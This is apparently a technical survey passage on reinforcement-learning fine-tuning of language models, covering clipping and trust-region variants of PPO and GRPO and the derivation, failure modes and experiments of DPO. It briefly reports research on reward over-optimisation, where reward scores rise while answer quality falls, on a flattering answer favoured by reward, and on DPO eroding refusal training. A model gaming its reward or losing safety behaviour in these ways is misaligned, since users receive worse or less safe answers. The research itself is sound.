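|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient weighted by ratios | None | Collapsed |
| CISPO | None, but weights capped at 3 | Collapsed sooner |
| MiniRL | PPO clipping, measured from recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |
| MiniRL with capped weights | The same, with weights capped at 3 | Collapsed sooner |
| DPPO with total variation or KL divergence | Divergence from the generation engine's probabilities | Stable, with nearly perfect accuracy |

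As is common in open-source programs, MiniRL recalculates the old policy's probabilities in the training back end after the generation engine has written the answers. It measures policy change from these recalculated probabilities, which leaves out the difference between the two engines' probabilities. When Qi and colleagues made the same change to the stable KL version of DPPO, that difference grew and training collapsed. Avoiding the recalculation also saves about 25% of the training computation.

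To find which updates destabilised training, they returned to the policy gradient with no limit and blocked only updates on tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 from the generation engine's value. Blocking these updates stabilised training, although they made up at most 0.5% of the total. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not stabilise training, nor did measuring the fall from recomputed probabilities.

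This is good evidence that a few large penalties caused the collapse in this model, but it does not show that ratio clipping would have missed them. When a probability falls by at least 0.5, the ratio is at most 0.5, so PPO with ε = 0.2 would have blocked all of these updates if it had used the generation engine's probabilities. The test supports having a limit and measuring it from the right policy more strongly than it supports replacing the ratio.

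Chen and colleagues attribute instability to penalties that clipping wrongly removes, while Qi and colleagues attribute it to penalties that are too large. Both explanations could be right because they probably concern different tokens. Garbled text tends to contain unlikely tokens, for which small numerical errors change the ratio a lot. The damaging updates in the stability test, by contrast, affected tokens whose initial probability was at least 0.5.

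### Does clipping rare tokens slow learning?

Qi and colleagues tested this more directly by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model using GRPO with DAPO's higher upper limit. Removing both clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 sped up learning substantially. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but entropy then collapsed and performance fell. DAPO's higher upper limit therefore seems to address only part of the problem.

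In a related run, the tokens that clipping affected most often included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". These can affect the direction of a solution, but the lists also included "the" and punctuation, so the lists don't show that clipping mainly affects important reasoning steps.

In five larger experiments with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO with the raised limit. CISPO collapsed in one of these experiments and GRPO in another. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, DPPO without routing replay beat the other methods when they used routing replay.

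Faster learning can also lead to faster over-optimisation. In a test with a learned reward model, DPPO raised the reward score from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but its results on AlpacaEval, a separate test of answer quality, got worse. At step 150, DPPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO.

### Wider limits for rarer tokens

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also bases its limit on a divergence but converts it into a range of ratios for each token, from the smallest to the largest that any policy within the divergence limit could give it. With total variation, the range is 1 ± δ/p, where p is the token's old probability. This is the same test as DPPO's binary approximation, since |w − 1| ≤ δ/p means the probability has changed by at most δ. The main BandPO experiments use KL divergence, which requires finding the range numerically.

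*Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes RIPO, which uses the range 1 ± √(δ/p). The range comes from an approximation of the KL divergence in which each token contributes ½p(w − 1)².

The table gives the range of new probabilities within which a token keeps its gradient, using settings from the papers.

| Old probability | PPO, ε = 0.2 | DPPO, δ = 0.15 | BandPO, KL limit of 0.05 | RIPO, δ = 0.02 |
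|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00012 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.0015 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

All three alternatives let the probabilities of rare tokens change more than PPO does, and those of very common tokens change less. But they differ by a factor of 100 in how far they let a probability of 0.0001 rise.

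Across four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, BandPO averaged 0.8 to 3.1 points more on three maths competitions than GRPO with the raised upper limit. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment three times. Loosening BandPO's limit for common tokens to match the raised limit lowered average scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This effect is small, but it supports the claim that common tokens need a tighter limit, which the stability test did not settle.

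### Ratios for whole answers and prefixes

GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, give it as

(π_new(answer)/π_old(answer))^(1/length)

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Because averaging makes changes look small, the clipping range extends only about 0.001 on either side of 1. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 100 and the rest have ratios of 1. The answer's ratio is 1.0046, so if the advantage is positive, all 1,000 tokens lose their gradients. If one token's ratio is 2 and another's is 0.5, they cancel out and GSPO registers no change.

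EPIC uses the product of the ratios up to and including the current token. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, start from the exact performance-difference identity behind TRPO, rewritten as an average over the old policy's answers:

J(new) − J(old) = E[Σ w₁w₂…wₜ·Aₜ]

The product of the token ratios corrects for how likely the new policy is to reach each position, a correction that PPO's single-token ratio omits. If 500 consecutive tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, PPO clips none of them, although the new policy is about 145 times as likely as the old one to produce that passage.

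EPIC's limits on the product widen as the answer gets longer, and they are wider where the old policy gave the tokens low probabilities. With the published settings and a typical token probability of 0.7, the upper limit after 500 tokens is about 3.75, so EPIC would have stopped the drift in this example much earlier. To avoid extreme gradients in long answers, the implementation takes the t-th root of the product and of its limits, so the objective used in practice differs from the exact formula.

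Li and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with eight gradient steps per batch, and averaged the scores over four maths benchmarks and three runs.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% |
| GSPO | 32.8% |
| RIPO | 33.0% |
| CTPO, another method based on cumulative ratios | 34.0% |
| DAPO | 35.5% |
| EPIC | 39.3% |

The other methods used their default clipping settings, which may not suit so many steps on old data. The comparison also leaves out DPPO, CISPO and BandPO.

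### Penalties instead of hard limits

Like PPO's clipping, DPPO's limit doesn't pull the policy back once a token has passed it. Yao and colleagues therefore propose divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO), which maximises

E[w·A − (|A|/2δ)·π_old·(w − 1)²]

This is the objective of SPO, the quadratic-penalty method tested earlier on robots, with the penalty multiplied by the token's old probability. As a token moves in the direction its advantage favours, its gradient shrinks, reaches zero when the probability has changed by δ, and then reverses. In SPO, the gradient reaches zero and reverses at a fixed ratio instead, so a rare token can get a very large corrective gradient.

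In six experiments, DRPO matched or beat the best of GRPO, SPO, DPPO and a version with no limit. DPPO was stable on the 30-billion-parameter base model but often learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. Yao and colleagues found that applying DRPO's penalty only beyond DPPO's limit worked about as well as full DRPO, so they credit most of the gain to pulling the policy back towards the old one.

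The paper gives a threshold of 12.5 for DRPO, which makes this explanation harder to assess. If this number is δ, the gradient can never reverse, because a probability can't change by more than 1. It may instead be a coefficient on the penalty.

### Conflicting results and the lack of a common test

The evidence on ratio penalties is mixed. Yao and colleagues found SPO generally unstable, especially with 8-bit numbers. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) tested the same penalty on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found it more stable than GRPO. GRPO became unstable with about eight passes over each batch and in most cases collapsed with 16, while the penalty kept training stable for longer at similar accuracy. The studies differed in model type, numerical precision and the width of the limit, and any of these could explain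 the disagreement.

Researchers also disagree about whether every run needs a limit. Qi and colleagues call one essential even at very low learning rates. In later experiments by Yao and colleagues, performance without a limit held steady in three of six settings but dropped in the other three, with accuracy in one falling from 25% to 17%. The two papers share four authors, so they are not fully independent evidence for divergence-based limits.

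Results for RIPO also conflict. Cai and colleagues report that RIPO surpassed existing methods, but it scored below DAPO in the EPIC comparison. Four people worked on both papers, so inexperience with RIPO probably doesn't explain the conflict. The larger number of gradient steps per batch may have contributed.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes another method, CPPO, comes closest to testing the methods under equal conditions. CPPO extends DPPO with a limit that tightens as changes build up over the preceding tokens. All methods had the same training window for each model, and the scores are their best averages on three years of AIME problems.

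| Model | GRPO | CISPO | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, first version | 27.9 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, second version | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| 30 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 38.2 | Collapsed | 49.2 | 54.8 |

CISPO slightly outperformed DPPO on the three smaller models, which fits poorly with the idea that training without a firm limit always fails. On the largest model, DPPO had a substantial advantage. Mixture-of-experts models are prone to larger gaps between engines, so limits based on probability may matter most for them. CPPO and DPPO used the same distance measure and threshold scale, so their comparison is the best controlled. However, CPPO's developers ran it, and the developers of DPPO, BandPO, EPIC and DRPO also ran the tests in which their own methods did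 best.

Developers of large models have not settled on one rule either. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO's whole-answer ratio, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 still clip individual token ratios with GRPO.

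## DPO: learning from preference pairs without a reward model

DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs. Unlike PPO, GRPO and related algorithms, it doesn't generate new answers during training or score them. DPO's loss is almost the same as the one RLHF uses to train a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the KL-penalised objective that PPO maximises in RLHF.

### The optimal policy in closed form

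For a single prompt x, the objective is

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

Since r equals β log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β·E[log(π(y | x)/(π_ref(y | x)·e^(r(x, y)/β)))]

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this would be −β times a KL divergence. It isn't one, because the products π_ref·e^(r/β) don't add up to 1 over all answers. Their sum is

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x)·e^(r(x, y)/β)

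and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·e^(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

The objective then becomes

β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

In the earlier example of a flattering answer, the reference policy gave A 0.1% of the time, and the rewards were 1 for A and 0 for B. With β = 0.2, multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.001 × e⁵ ≈ 0.148 for A and 0.999 for B. Dividing A's product by the sum of the two gives its optimal probability, 0.148/1.147, or about 0.13, the same value it reached under the penalty in that example.

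This formula is older than DPO. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior over responses and the reward as evidence that updates it.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids computing Z(x) by training the policy towards π* with PPO on sampled answers.

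### From the optimal policy to a loss

DPO avoids the sum in another way. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula, which RLHF uses to train reward models, depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels:

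P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)))

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy being trained and chooses its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

−E[log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))], where r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

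The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that have become more likely than they were under the reference policy and negative for those that have become less likely.

Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference policy, and the rejected answer has log-probabilities of −50 and −47. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the policy predicts the recorded preference with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. The same derivation works for rankings of more than two answers, where Z(x) also cancels.

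### What the implicit reward can represent

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) doesn't exclude any rewards that matter for this problem.

Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, because the extra amount multiplies every term in Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels when the policy is normalised. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every set of equivalent rewards includes exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, from any reward r gives the equivalent reward β log(π*/π_ref), where π* is the optimal policy for r.

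For example, if two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 1, then log Z is 0.62. The equivalent implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, which still differ by 1.

The theorem requires β to be positive and the reference policy to give every answer a nonzero probability. It also allows π to be any distribution, so it doesn't show that a particular neural network can represent the policy it describes.

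The cancellation is also why DPO needs no critic. DPO always compares two answers to the same prompt, so any baseline that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

### The gradient

For one pair, gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the parameters in the direction

β·σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w))·[∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

The terms in brackets raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the rejected one's. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of the wrong order under the implicit rewards. Training starts from the reference policy, where all implicit rewards are zero, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.95 when the rejected answer's implicit reward is 3 points higher than the preferred answer's, and 0.05 when it is 3 points lower.

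β determines how far the policy has to move before the weight fades. At β = 1, a lead of 3 points requires the log-probability gap between the two answers to grow by 3 from its value under the reference policy. At β = 0.1 it has to grow by 30. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference policy, as it does in PPO-based training.

The reference policy affects the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, training would keep pushing the two answers in each pair apart equally strongly, no matter how well the policy already ranked them. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted method of this kind, called unlikelihood training, on summaries of Reddit posts, and its output was mostly the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

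### The two-action example

Suppose again that action A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, and that the reference policy chooses them equally often. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins σ(1) = 73.1% of comparisons. With θ as the policy's logit, the difference between the implicit rewards is βθ, and the average loss is

−0.731 log σ(βθ) − 0.269 log σ(−βθ)

The loss is lowest when σ(βθ) = 0.731, so θ = 1/β. The optimal probability of A is therefore σ(1/β), which is 0.731 at β = 1 and about 0.99995 at β = 0.1. The closed-form solution of the penalised reward problem, e^(1/β)/(e^(1/β) + 1), also equals σ(1/β), so the two methods agree for every β. At β = 1, the policy chooses A exactly as often as A wins comparisons, but only because the reference policy was evenly split.

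DPO also recovers from a large step more easily than the plain policy gradient. With β = 1, the first gradient is 0.231, so a step of size 40 takes the logit to 9.2 and A's probability to 0.9999. At that point the policy gradient almost vanishes, but the DPO gradient is −0.27, which is larger in magnitude than at the start and points back towards the optimum. This is because the policy now wrongly ranks every comparison that B won, so each of them has a weight of almost 1 in the gradient. If A had won every comparison, nothing in the loss would stop the logit from growing, whatever the value of β.

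### When DPO and reward-based training agree

The two-action policy can represent any probability, and its dataset covers every action. Language models meet neither condition exactly.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the derivation assumes the policy can set the probability of each answer to each prompt independently. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so changing one probability changes others. They prove that DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the network can represent, where closeness is weighted towards pairs that appear more often in the dataset. The final policy can therefore depend on which answers the dataset compares most often, even if every label is reliable.

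Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared the best policies that the two methods could produce with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | Reward-based training is at least as good | Either can be better |

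A reward model can easily be weaker than the policy it trains. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, was much smaller than its largest policy. But when data is limited, a separate reward model can have an advantage even if both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only a few of many features affect the reward, and proved that a reward model designed to find a few relevant features needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

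Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods return the same policy from any dataset, even a finite one, if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards, the best policies are among those the network can represent, and the optimisation is perfect.

Poor coverage is another problem, because the loss depends only on answers that appear in the pairs. Suppose the two-action example has a third answer, C, which has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy and appears in no pair. At β = 1, a policy that gives A 73% and B 27% has the lowest possible loss. A policy that gives A 7.3%, B 2.7% and C 90% has the same loss, because the ratio of A to B is the same. However, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 5.9, compared with 0.11 for the first policy.

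PPO would generate C, score it and subtract the KL penalty. DPO includes the penalty only implicitly, through the reference probabilities in its loss (Liu, Fang et al., 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) proved that a DPO-trained policy can end up infinitely far from the reference policy in KL divergence when the data don't cover all answers. DPO is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if the reference policy gives a reasonable probability to every answer that any candidate policy might produce. Reward-based training needs this only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy.

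Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the optimal policy to give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The flattery example violates this condition, since A has the higher reward but an optimal probability of only 0.13. However, the two methods still agree, because 0.13 is the optimum for both, and the derivation never uses the extra condition. Yang and colleagues are right that a falling DPO loss shows only that the policy favours the preferred answers more than the reference policy did. The policy may still give the rejected answers a higher probability.

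### Computation compared with PPO

| | PPO with a reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in use | Policy, critic, reward model, reference policy | Policy, reference policy |
| Networks that learn during this stage | Policy and critic | Policy |
| New answers during training | For every batch | None |
| Training data | Prompts, after a separate stage that trains the reward model on pairs | Preference pairs |
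| KL penalty | Calculated on the policy's own answers | Implicit in the loss |

DPO can run without keeping the reference policy in memory. The reference policy and the dataset stay fixed, so a program can compute all the reference log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes using this method to train a 70-billion-parameter model. The training code also processed the two answers in each pair separately, which saved more memory and left the training loss almost unchanged.

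The policy must still process two sequences for each pair. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that both contain the same prompt, so the policy processes it twice unless the implementation shares that computation. Storing the reference log-probabilities also requires the reference policy to stay fixed during the run.

The comparison in the table leaves out the work of generating and labelling the answer pairs, which is necessary unless a suitable public dataset exists. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the answers as the reference policy. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune another model on the preferred answers and use it instead, so that the reference policy assigns a reasonable probability to the answers in the dataset.

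The loss takes only a few lines of code, but good settings were not obvious at first. The 2023 experiments mostly used β = 0.1, batches of 64 and a learning rate of one millionth. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that after the paper appeared in May 2023, researchers took until about the autumn to work out which data and settings made DPO work well, including the surprisingly low learning rate.

### The 2023 experiments

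Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they explain why so many researchers adopted the method.

In the first task, a model continued the opening words of a film review and earned a reward for positive sentiment. A pretrained sentiment classifier provided the true reward, so the researchers could measure reward and KL divergence exactly as the objective defines them. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores determined the preferred continuation in each of the six pairs per opening.

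The experiment included 22 training runs across all the methods, with different values of β for DPO and different target KL divergences for PPO. Each policy was evaluated every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly instead of using a learned reward model.

Errors in a learned reward model can't explain that last result. PPO and DPO also have the same objective here, so the gap probably reflects how well each run optimised it. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap, although the researchers had already adjusted PPO's settings and normalised its rewards. DPO did well even though the pairs broke its assumption that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, since the answer with the higher score always won.

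The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always chooses the most likely token, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell to about that of GPT-J before fine-tuning, while DPO's was much more stable.

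The researchers then tested the same two policies on news articles, which were not part of either policy's preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, and PPO's did so in 26%. At a temperature of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. PPO's training had also used extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which one might expect to help it generalise.

The dialogue experiment did not include a working PPO model. The researchers tried a publicly available one, but they couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model, Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-128 sampling with a learned reward model as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as this substitute or better, and needed only one answer per prompt. This is good evidence that DPO was efficient, but it doesn't show much about how a well-trained PPO model would have compared.

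### Checking the judge

Most of these results depend on GPT-4's judgement, so Rafailov and colleagues asked 25 volunteers, mainly Stanford students, to compare Reddit summaries. The table shows how often each method's summary beat one from PPO at a temperature of 0. GPT-4 judged them with two prompts, one only about which summary covered the important points better and the other also about conciseness.

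| Judge | DPO | Supervised model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |

People agreed with each other on 65% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO, and GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with them on 67%, so by this measure it was as reliable as another person. But changing the prompt reversed the result between DPO and PPO. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers used the concise prompt for their main results.

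The human preference for DPO is the stronger evidence, although it comes from only about 150 different pairs of summaries. It suggests that DPO has a real but modest advantage over this particular PPO model.

GPT-4 also made some obvious mistakes in the dialogue task, where the researchers did not run a similar check with people. One prompt asked for 7 plus 2. The DPO model answered correctly but then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The preferred answer in the dataset was 11, which GPT-4 chose and described as accurate.

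## DPO's failure modes and its record against PPO

The assumptions behind DPO rarely hold exactly for language models. As a result, DPO can drift far from the reference policy, make good answers less likely, or favour answers that are absent from the preference data. It has performed worse than PPO in several comparisons, but the best-controlled experiment suggests that most of the gap comes from training on previously generated answers rather than from DPO's loss function.

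### One-sided labels remove the effect of β

The two-action example showed that DPO has no finite optimum if one action wins every comparison. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why β can't prevent this. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any KL penalty.

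The problem starts well before the labels are unanimous. If a share q of people prefer y_w to y_l, DPO's ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of y_w against y_l by

(q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

according to a formula in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

| Share preferring y_w | Change in odds, β = 1 | Change in odds, β = 0.1 |
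|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | None |
| 80% | 4 times | About a million times |
| 99% | 99 times | About 10²⁰ times |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

Preference datasets often have one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous even if many people would have disagreed. Even with three labels per pair, a preference that 80% of people share would come out 3–0 about half the time.

In theory, a reward model trained on the same labels should also reach infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues point out that reward models underfit in practice. The rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty in PPO still has an effect. DPO loses this accidental protection because it skips the reward model, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

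Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability of beating an answer from a fixed comparison policy, minus the usual KL penalty. This probability can't exceed 1, so it can't overwhelm the penalty. The loss for one pair is

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))

Increasing h always lowers DPO's loss, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β) and rises if h goes past that value. If A wins every comparison and the reference policy gives A and its alternative equal probability, IPO's optimal probability of A is σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, whereas DPO's is 1 at all three values of β.

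However, the same β has different effects in DPO and IPO. When A wins 73.1% of comparisons and β = 1, DPO gives A a probability of 0.73 and IPO gives it 0.56.

In a test with three actions, Azar and colleagues compared each pair once, and one action won both of its comparisons. DPO learned to choose only that action at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They ran no experiments on language models.

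*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO's fixed target pushes nearly equal answers further apart than their true rewards justify, and separates answers of very different quality too little. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can also reach zero loss on a pair while still giving the rejected answer a higher probability. With β = 0.1, this happens if the reference policy made the rejected answer more than about 150 times as likely as the preferred one. That is a difference of only 5 in log-probability, which is small for long answers.

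Training on pairs of answers of similar quality is another way to restrain DPO. Llama 3's developers discarded such pairs. Chen and colleagues included them in translation and summarisation experiments, still labelling one answer in each pair the winner. DPO then stayed closer to the reference policy but usually did worse at the task. Two modified losses that explicitly treat these pairs as ties avoided the drop.

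### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected answer −47, and training moves them to −45 and −60. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the preferred answer is now 20 times less likely. The lost probability must have gone to other answers.

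Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is harmless if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. To see where the probability goes, they trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

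| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" |

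The harm occurs when the preferred and rejected answers mean nearly the same thing. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for that token. Training on one pair moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those two token vectors are similar, their shared part mostly cancels out, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's score more than the preferred token's.

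For example, suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction (0, −1). This leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" and raises that of "Yes". If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, a step of length 3 changes them to 0.46, 0.003 and 0.54. "No" is now about 170 times as likely as "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

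For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors for the two answers. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs, grouped by score. The preferred answers' probability fell further when the two answers were more similar, and it rose in the least similar subset. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

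Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that each model had written. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on new prompts. Training for helpfulness can't explain the falls, because the models were being trained only to refuse.

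A common repair adds a supervised term, −λ log π(y_w | x), which directly rewards making the preferred answer more likely. According to the DPO survey by Liu and colleagues, two methods from the same period as DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, already included such a term in their losses. In the refusal experiment, the supervised term prevented the decline, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, and keeping more brought the problem back. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with the IPO loss, so switching to it does not reliably avoid the problem.

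A fall in the probability of the preferred answers can be harmless. Developers often train the reference policy on the preferred answers first, so those answers are roughly typical of what it writes. Any move away from the reference policy then makes them less likely on average. In the summarisation experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, quality at first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, then declined.

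### Answers that nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a more extreme version of the earlier example with an uncompared answer, C. The reference policy gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third, and the dataset contains one comparison, which the first answer won. If the policy gives the first answer with probability a and the second with probability b, the DPO loss is

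log(1 + (b/a)^β)

DPO's loss is zero whenever the policy never gives the rejected answer and sometimes gives the preferred one, even if it gives a third answer 90% of the time. If the reference policy never gives that third answer, PPO's objective rules out such a policy because the KL penalty is infinite.

The example breaks DPO's condition that every answer has some probability under the reference policy. If the third answer has a reference probability of 0.001, as C did, PPO no longer rules it out completely. With β = 0.1, PPO's best policy favours the third answer over the first if the reward model overrates the third by more than about 0.62.

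The loss allows this shift but doesn't cause it. If each answer had an independent logit, training on the pair would raise the first answer's logit, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged, so the third would become less likely. In a network with shared parameters, an update meant for two answers also affects others, as in the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes".

Xu and colleagues saw the shift in a small test with eight prompts, eight possible answers to each and a simple neural network. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also gave some missing answers too high a score, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a similar shift with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses when a recurrent network learned from a single pair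 of short sequences. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that the IPO loss also has infinitely many solutions when some answers never appear in the comparisons.

One repair is to bring the reference policy closer to the data, and another is to bring the data closer to the policy. Xu and colleagues tried both on a safety dataset, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned only on general instructions. A separate model scored helpfulness relative to a published baseline.

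| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after supervised training on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
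| PPO after supervised training on the dataset's safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

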